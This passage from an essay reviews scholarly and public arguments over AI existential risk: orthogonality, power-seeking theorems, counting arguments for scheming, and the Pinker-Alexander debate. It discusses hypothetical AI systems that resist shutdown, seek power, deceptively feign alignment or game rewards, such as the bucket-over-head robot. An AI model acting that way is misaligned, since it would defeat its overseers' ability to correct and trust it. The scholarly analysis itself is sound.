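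The evidence is weaker against critics who accept that the speakers are sincere. Bender and Hanna write that sellers sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, but that what matters is whether it sells, which is a claim about the effects of warnings. Alexander answers that such a plot would be very stupid, and Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that a company that frightens the public is likely to attract more regulation.

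There is little direct evidence about how warnings of extinction affect investment in AI. Marcus says that investors add billions every time someone issues such a warning, while Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Neither observation can show that the warnings were the cause. Even if a company had profited, that would not refute a premise of the risk argument, since a company can profit from a real danger.

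### Why critics answer the public version

Some critics have explained why they answer public claims rather than the longer arguments. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Statement on AI Risk. They granted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a future system wiping out humanity. But the statement called for making that risk a global priority, and they argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. They also objected that the executives who signed it were well placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the regulations these executives proposed would entrench that power. Both objections concern how governments respond to a public statement, and could be right whether or not Carlsmith's premises are true.

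Lazar and colleagues argue that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres. If the signatories think the danger is far off and depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, Lazar and colleagues say, harms that are already happening should come first. This challenge was reasonable in 2023, but it leaves out people who expect the danger within about ten years and think the preparations will take most of that time. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance within a decade is a reason to start now even if today's models are safe.

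The two sides are closer on policy than the headlines suggest. Lazar and colleagues want institutions that reduce present harms and also prepare for new dangers. Brauner and Chan take extinction seriously, and they argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could help prevent it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

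Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give a more practical reason for choosing a popular target. They wanted to answer people who say that their work will destroy the world, but found "no standard argument to respond to", so they chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They are right that no single text represents everyone who warns of catastrophe, which also means that their answer to the book does not answer Carlsmith.

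## What critics in philosophy and technical writing argue against

Barnett and colleagues complained that the AI risk argument had no standard form to answer. Philosophers usually deal with this by writing out one author's premises, most often Bostrom's or Carlsmith's, and attacking one of those premises. Technical writers, many of them AI researchers who post on forums, tend to attack a single inference. In both cases, readers can check whether anyone holds the view being criticized and which other versions of the argument the objection does not address.

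### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon criticize a two-premise argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end.

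Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks false, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, and a mind that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. Chess programs already surpass people at finding good moves, but they deal only with the board and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this would not also consider whether winning is worth it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the "wise fool problem".

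The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goal, but would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. It would usually keep its goal, though it would change it if, for example, a stronger AI offered it a mountain of paperclips to do so.

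To test this, put the narrower meaning into both premises:

1. People could realistically build AI that far surpasses them at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of skill at achieving goals can go with any goals.
3. So there could be AI that has goals fatal to humanity and that people cannot control.

The key word now keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, so the charge of ambiguity fails. The chess program is not a counterexample to the first premise, because it works in only one environment. A system that succeeds in a wide range of environments has to predict what people will do, including when they might turn it off. Müller and Cannon's question about reflection still casts doubt on the second premise, because a mind that understood enough might be moved by moral reasons, whatever goal it started with.

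Häggström accepts that this is possible, but it would require that moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but gives them some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case the machine might have reason to turn human bodies into something that feels more of it.

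The repaired argument still shows only that such an AI *could* exist. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending this claim and then relying on a stronger one, that hostile goals are likely. The objection is fair to anyone who treats orthogonality as a forecast, but it does not affect Ngo and colleagues, who argue separately about the goals training produces. Carlsmith also avoids the ambiguity of the word "intelligent" by listing the abilities his systems need. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people design or use it badly, so their objection does not apply to the misuse and accident versions of the risk argument.

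### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and four co-authors.

A toy case illustrates their result. A robot can take one of two actions. The first switches it off for good, which leaves one possible end state. The second keeps it running and lets it choose among three others. Nobody knows what the robot values, so suppose the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal three times in four. If staying on let the robot choose among 99 end states instead of three, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

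The theorem does not require random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and only six of those give the largest number to the "off" state. In general, suppose that the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, and that no third action leads to either set. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

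They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\* is the value of the best policy starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward at *s* itself, *γ* measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. This is roughly how well an agent could do from *s*, whatever it turned out to want. If the rewards in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position that leads to one end state has a power of 0.5, and a position with a choice of three has a power of 0.75.

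Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with enough concern for the future would gather resources at the expense of other agents. The argument for catastrophe depends on something like this conjecture.

Early on, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner withdrew the claim that agents tend to seek control over the future, because his power-seeking theorems did not quite show it and one of them was "a bit tautological". He still thought a general theorem probably existed. Later, in the memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into the theorems. They describe policies that earn the most reward possible. But current training methods use reward to adjust a network's internal settings, and Turner sees no good reason to assume that the resulting network will try to maximise reward.

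The forum commenter Jannes Elstner agrees that Turner's theorems concern a collection of possible agents rather than any particular one, but points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards trained agents. Thorstad answers that this work, too, is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which falls short of seeking power over people.

### From keeping options open to taking over

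Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's six premises and argues that two of them, on the difficulty of alignment and on power-seeking, depend on instrumental convergence. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
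- Many would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The first claim can therefore be true while the second and third are false. He argues that the risk argument depends on the third claim.

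Thorstad has several objections to using Turner's theorems to support the argument. One is that they mainly help to show that an AI already trying to take over would resist being switched off, which does not explain why it would try to take over. Another is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Adapted to the toy case, it replaces the "off" state with nine harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and from which it can never return. Nine of the twelve end states are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning the robot will choose to go there three times in four. If that reasoning is sound, adding harmless states like these is an easy fix for the danger. If instead a clever robot would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the number of states does not predict behaviour, and the original "three times in four" is unsupported too.

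A defender could reply that outcomes in the outside world differ far more than ways of counting sheep do. This is plausible, but it assumes something about the robot's preferences, and the theorems were meant to hold without any such assumption.

Thorstad also argues that the "three times in four" figure reflects an observer's ignorance of the robot's values. A robot that values being off most will switch itself off every time. Other arrangements of its values matter only if it could easily have had them. Suppose Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values he places on these acts would make him prefer a crime, but he does not think he could easily have had such values.

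Ngo and colleagues try to show that training could easily produce the wrong values. Thorstad accepts that it sometimes does. For example, one system, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he says that no known example comes close to a system willing to disempower humanity, and that many involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. This response counts against the old picture of a machine that follows an instruction literally because it understands nothing else. But it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a deceptively aligned system would give the same answer.

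Thorstad also demands more than Carlsmith's argument requires. His third claim is about what a wide range of agents would be *likely* to do, but Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to seek power harmfully. If takeover attempts are unlikely for most agents, Yudkowsky's near-certainty is wrong, but Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent could still be right. Thorstad thinks the present level of international concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, while Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger.

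### What random desires favour

Turner's theorems count ways of assigning rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks the broader question of what a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would probably do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that in a single choice between any two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, but he also finds three biases.

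The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so a gamble is less often the best or the worst option. In his example with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable one about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent.

The second bias is towards having more choices later. Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of the others. If there are five prizes, today's is the best only one time in five, so she waits four times in five. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy case, and Gallow agrees with Turner on this point.

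The third is towards keeping her desires. If Sia keeps them, she can choose between two outcomes, but if she changes them, her new desires will determine the outcome. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore require her to keep her desires, so with similar random values for each outcome, she keeps them two times in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, the other items on Bostrom's list. The desire for more choices can even lead Sia to risk her life. She will probably play Russian roulette if surviving leads to further choices and the safe option leads to none. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents create situations in which she has to choose. Gallow adds that a bias towards an act does not make it likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034,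 but will probably say neither.

The best reply to Gallow is to question how he draws Sia's desires. He assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other, so knowing how much she likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict how much she likes one with a million and one. Real goals usually have more structure. An agent that wants more of something will like many similar worlds, and resources would help it reach most of them, so the model may miss convergence in the agents that worry Bostrom. Gallow could answer that this adds an assumption about what the agent wants. Either way, the question becomes what desires real systems will have, which Gallow says needs empirical work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also regard the strength of instrumental convergence as unsettled. They note that a state can seek power without wanting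 to obliterate all its competitors.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Häggström's account suggests a reply, since an agent deciding today whether to change its goal tomorrow still has today's goal and can see that the change would make that goal harder to achieve. If Southan and colleagues are right, the case for deceptive alignment is weaker, because it assumes that a system wants to protect its goal. Carlsmith's argument would be weakened less, because a system can seek power without caring whether its goals last.

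### How much of this scholarship there is

In 2025 Swoboda and colleagues found "hardly any" rigorous scholarship on the sceptical side. By the end of that year, the journal Philosophical Studies alone had published at least five papers that challenge a premise of the argument or its support, including one by Gallow and one by Southan and colleagues. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an act to "promote" a goal and whether existing answers can support Bostrom's argument. Adam Bales questioned whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility, and Thorstad disputed the intelligence explosion. Thorstad's paper on power-seeking followed in June 2026.

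"Hardly any" was therefore too strong, but the literature is still small, and much of it is about instrumental convergence. Most of these papers dispute the support for one step of the argument without arguing that the overall risk is low.

Supporters of the AI risk argument, and organisations close to them, helped to fund or publish some of this criticism. Gallow wrote his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, which published the Statement on AI Risk. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published Thorstad's 2024 paper, and the paper by Southan and colleagues came out of a project linked to the same institute. These critics had read the scholarly version of the argument.

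### Counting possible schemers

Outside the journals, one of the sharpest disputes is over an argument from Carlsmith's later work on "scheming", another name for deceptive alignment. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with a wide range of long-term goals, because almost any of them gives it a reason to play along.
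3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the systems that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training should therefore be expected to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which Turner quotes at length in his memo. They show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to match answers to pairs has more than 430 million digits. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. Almost every way of getting those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so by this reasoning the network should fail on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

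In the comments on the essay, Hubinger agreed that counting behaviours in this way is invalid, but said his own counting arguments had never done so. He had counted settings of a network's internal numbers, or used a measure that gives more weight to behaviours that a short program can produce.

Counting settings of the network instead of behaviours can reverse the result. Suppose 100 bad behaviours each arise from one setting, and a single good behaviour arises from 900. Bad behaviours outnumber good ones 100 to one, but a setting chosen at random produces the good behaviour nine times in ten. Hubinger's reply is therefore sound on this point, because an objection to counting behaviours does not refute a count of settings. But defenders would still have to do that count, and according to Turner, Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the possible settings well enough. Turner thinks the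 measure based on short programs has even less to do with neural networks. For now, counting gives little reason to expect scheming, though that is not evidence that scheming will not happen.

A commenter on the memo suggests that some scheming might be manageable. If training on human feedback turned a harmless model into a schemer without teaching it anything new, developers could train another copy of the original model as an equally capable monitor.

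Turner limits his conclusion to models that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback. He does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. He still worries about people giving AI agents large projects, about competition to automate economic decisions and about misuse by states. His critique therefore weakens one reason to expect deceptive alignment, but does not affect the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Carlsmith's six premises do not require scheming either, although scheming would make them more likely to be true.

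### Gaps that a worried researcher found

Katja Grace's list of counterarguments, written for AI Impacts in 2022, is unusual because she works on AI risk herself and takes the case she criticises seriously. She sets out the basic case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad, and the future will then probably be bad. She calls her objections "gaps" and says someone may already have filled them. For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if it turned out to matter.

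One gap in the argument is that "goal-directed" can describe systems that aren't strict maximisers. A system that strictly maximises a quantity has reason to control anything that affects that quantity. But many systems, from thermostats to people, push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, but never thinks of manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology. If strict maximisers do unexpected damage, companies have a reason to prefer systems like the one Grace describes.

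Grace also questions the coherence argument, because an agent that tries to make its preferences consistent may fail. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are as inconsistent as before, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

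Another gap is how closely an AI's values must match human ones. People disagree about values without causing catastrophe, so a small difference may be harmless. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, so systems that learn values from examples may not make such large mistakes either.

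One weakness of the comparison is that an image generator only has to produce typical faces, while a system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome may find cases where the score is wrong, like the simulated claw that only seemed to be holding the ball. Grace also makes an exception for a system that pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

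She adds that an AI needs long-term goals to be dangerous in this way. One that wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources.

These gaps weaken Bostrom's argument and that of Ngo and colleagues, since both depend on systems that pursue misaligned goals over long periods. They are also good reasons to give Carlsmith's third and fourth premises a probability below 100%, as he already does. They do little to weaken the argument about gradual loss of control, because an economy full of limited AI systems, each making some company more profitable, is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

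### Direction and speed

The philosopher Dan Williams has a different target. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims:

1. Within a few years, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task.
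3. Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives.

Each of the three claims is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, among them Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). But Williams thinks their best arguments show at most that change will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than claimed. In his view, none of them shows that AI is heading in a different direction, or even settles how fast change will come.

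One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

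None of Williams's three claims is about misaligned goals or human extinction. Someone could accept all three and expect a golden age, or reject their timing and still accept Carlsmith's six premises. Doubts about speed matter most for *AI 2027* and for Bostrom's sudden jump. Williams reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. If progress returned to the seven-month rate, an ability expected in two years would take about four. That delay would badly disrupt the timetable of *AI 2027*, but Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070.

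## Exchanges over whether the critic had misread the argument

Ten years before Williams's essay, critics and defenders were already arguing about what follows if AI progress is slow. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a poll about the timing of superintelligence to argue that experts did not see it as a threat, and two academics replied that he had missed the argument. The same charge recurs in a long dispute over whether a capable AI would understand what people want, and Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander made versions of it against each other in the autumn of 2026. The charge is sometimes right, but the people making it have also misdescribed their critics.

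### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016, MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for much of the alarm, and complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of AI researchers. He then ran his own survey, asking fellows of the main US professional society for AI when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 6 people chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that standard 74 of the 80 agreed with him.

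In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) objected that Oren Etzioni's poll had not asked anyone about danger. Russell had answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away, and Etzioni cited such answers as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same replies would support the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, since only a quarter had chosen "never". They also quoted Bostrom, who writes that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near.

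The texts support Dafoe and Russell on the main point. The premises that Betz found in *Superintelligence* concern what happens once AI reaches human level, and none of them includes a date. Bostrom even thought that the surveys gave too little weight to late dates. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had made the same point on behalf of people who were worried two years before Dafoe and Russell did, so they were not inventing a better argument to defend Bostrom. It predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but said that making it safe would take several decades of research. Someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years can accept all of that. To reject it, a critic would have to argue that the research will take less time or can wait.

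Etzioni had a stronger case against the public version of the argument. The bioethics news site BioEdge introduced his poll by asking whether readers would live long enough to be enslaved by AI, and reported that Bostrom had often made headlines by predicting that they might. It also quoted Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Bostrom says that "we have little idea when the detonation will occur", which fits Dafoe and Russell's account, but he adds that anyone who holds the bomb to their ear can hear "a faint ticking sound". Etzioni's poll would have been informative for a reader who took this to mean that the danger was close.

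Dafoe and Russell overreached when they used Bostrom's survey to counter Etzioni's. In Bostrom's survey, more than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe, and just 29 of the 100 had replied. Bostrom's survey at least included a question about harm, but it could not establish what experts in general believed about extinction.

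In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and defended his poll as new data. He left the central charge unanswered by not mentioning Bostrom's sentence about timing. The article later carried a milder headline, saying that most experts think AI is not "as much of a threat as you might think". Even this went beyond what the poll had asked. *The fearless side of the great debate* (2017), a guide to disputes over AI ethics, cites the article as its first source for the claim that most mainstream AI researchers think the doomsday fears are unfounded.

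Critics kept raising the timing objection. Russell answered it again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, a chapter of which became the magazine article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He asks whether people who discovered an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069 would say it was too soon to worry. When Etzioni wrote about the subject again, a commenter in the forum thread *New article from Oren Etzioni* suspected, but was not sure, that he was still misreading Bostrom, this time as saying that people must prepare for an early arrival however unlikely it is.

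### Knowing what people want and wanting it

In his 2012 article *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked a scenario in which people tell a machine to make them happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought the story contradicted itself, because a machine clever enough to outwit humanity could hardly be stupid enough to think that making people happy meant doing something they were all begging it not to do.

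Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the standard reply in the title of a 2013 LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. According to Bensinger, the argument doesn't require the machine to be confused, because it could know exactly what its makers meant and still act on the goal it has rather than the one they wish they had given it. He argues that the makers also couldn't leave it to work out safety for itself once it was clever enough, since only a machine that already cared about safety would do that as they wanted.

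Loosemore answered that Bensinger had misread him. He was arguing that a system which failed to notice such a glaring contradiction would make equally bad mistakes everywhere else, and so would never become powerful enough to be dangerous. He was not claiming that a clever machine would be kind. His 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, develops this argument and describes the imagined machine as treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that its reasoning is fallible.

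This is a better argument than the one Bensinger had answered, and it works against a machine that has the concept of happiness and applies it absurdly, but not against one that correctly pursues a different goal, such as a high dopamine reading. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they still use contraception, because knowing this gives them no reason to want children. Bostrom described his own version of the happiness machine in the same way in 2014: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." It is therefore a misreading to say that *Superintelligence* depends on an AI too dim to follow an instruction.

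The dispute changed when language models began to answer moral questions sensibly. To follow it, it helps to separate three things that "getting AI to understand our values" might mean. Take the dopamine drip again:

- **Understanding:** the system can predict that people would hate the drip.
- **Specifying:** its developers have some usable measure that gives the drip a low score and ordinary happiness a high one.
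- **Being moved:** the system avoids the drip because people would hate it.

Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued about the second of these in an October 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He denied that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. But he thought they had expected it to be very hard to write down a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones, and that GPT-4 could now tell them apart about as well as an ordinary person, so developers could simply ask it. He concluded that one part of the problem had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected and that they should say so, though he did not claim that this solved alignment.

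Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's model of the world, and that his institute had always been talking about preferences. He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to low-friction ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use them if anyone could build it, but better bearings should not make anyone much more hopeful of doing so. Barnett answered that he meant a judgement people can ask for and use, not what a model knows privately.

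One text they disagreed about was Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an imaginary device that can bring about any outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from its centre. A gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people cited the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to be unable to understand human values.

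He is right about that. The device has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand anything, and the essay makes no prediction about what an AI would know. But the essay still fits Barnett's reading well, because the owner cannot fully state what he wants. Bostrom treats the same difficulty as a separate obstacle in *Superintelligence*. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," he writes, so a programmer who wanted to use the word would first have to define it. Nobody had to define happiness for GPT-4. Yudkowsky's claim that the worry was always about preferences therefore makes the older literature sound more uniform than it was.

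Barnett's conclusion has limits too. A model that does well on ordinary cases may, like Grace's image generators, fail on the strange ones that a search for the highest score finds. And a good measure of human values does not guarantee that training will produce a system that pursues those values.

The order of events may matter more than either side's reading of the old essays. Bostrom warned that developers could not wait until an AI was intelligent enough to understand their intentions, because by then it would resist any change to its goals. GPT-4 understood much of what people mean while its developers could still retrain it at will. This is evidence against one reason for expecting failure, even though Bostrom, Bensinger and Yudkowsky had all said that understanding would not be enough.

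### Pinker before 2026

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, gave a more polished version of Loosemore's objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that the disaster scenarios refute themselves because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains yet causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

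The objection about the AI's blunders does not apply to Bostrom's argument, for the reasons Bensinger had given five years earlier, but the objection about testing does, because it challenges the argument's second and fourth steps. Carlsmith later spent much of his report on why people might use dangerous systems despite testing, and still gave his premise about the difficulty of alignment a probability of only 40 per cent.

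By 2022 Pinker was concentrating on the idea of intelligence itself. That June, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) published an essay by Pinker, his own response and Pinker's reply. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He reasoned that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since a strategy that is clever for winning a basketball game is stupid for losing one on purpose. He therefore expected "better and better gadgets", but no "omnipotent superintelligence".

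Aaronson proposed a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up copies of other great thinkers, and said most people would call the result superintelligent even though it would have limited power over the physical world and so would not be omnipotent.

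Pinker's answer included two arguments about speed. The first was that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a machine that only searches faster gains little. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, for example, a machine that searches a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten units more complex, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The second was that scientists have to wait for experiments. If they spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only roughly doubles their rate of progress.

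Aaronson was right to call the first argument a "switcheroo", because his machine was already as good as Einstein at finding the few theories worth considering before he sped it up. The argument about experiments is still a serious objection to any scenario in which AI remakes the world in a year or two, but a much less serious one to Carlsmith's, which allows almost fifty years.

Pinker also said that treating intelligence as a "wonder stuff" encouraged people to imagine machines with an "alpha-male lust for domination", or to worry about an AI given a single crude goal such as curing cancer. Bostrom's argument relies on instrumental convergence, not a desire to dominate, and the World Economic Forum article had already said that human extinction would be a side effect. The complaint about single goals has more support in the texts, since the paperclip maximiser has only one goal.

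Their second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), came in July and begins with a question from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Constantin asked why that general ability could not extend far beyond the human range. He answered that *g* measures differences between people and explains nothing about how minds work. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, he said, but this does not help anyone imagine a "supervehicle".

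Pinker also explained that by calling superintelligence "incoherent" he did not mean that the word was meaningless, but that superintelligence was like Superman, whom anyone would recognise but nobody will ever meet. Aaronson took this as a big change of position, and he had grounds to, since Pinker had called *general* intelligence "meaningless" in June. By Aaronson's definition, something people could recognise is coherent, so the remaining question was whether superintelligence could physically exist. He saw no reason why the human brain should be near the limit of intelligence, since the width of the birth canal and a shortage of energy had restricted its size.

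Pinker had other chances to discuss the scholarly version. He and Russell spent about forty minutes on a Future of Life Institute podcast discussing whether superintelligent AI is an existential threat, and Hanania published an email exchange with him in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. In 2023, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker said the case for alarm began with a couple of assumptions and went on by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". That is a fair general description of a chain of premises such as Carlsmith's, but it does not identify a premise that fails.

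### Two open letters

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate after a series of social media posts that he considered insulting. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he considered debates with an audience vote a spectator sport. He repeated that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous", beginning with a paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material. He also complained that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to AI, and then to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience".

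Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that his argument "requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious" than the claims that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a system will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

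The texts support Alexander on omniscience. Neither his letter nor Aaronson's posts claim it, and Aaronson had ruled it out in 2022. Alexander also had an answer to the point about cars. Models that translate better than their predecessors also write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without special training in those skills. Pinker could reply that newer cars are also better than older ones in most respects, and nobody explains this by a general car power. But for the first step of the AI risk argument, it is enough that each generation of models is better at nearly everything, whatever the explanation.

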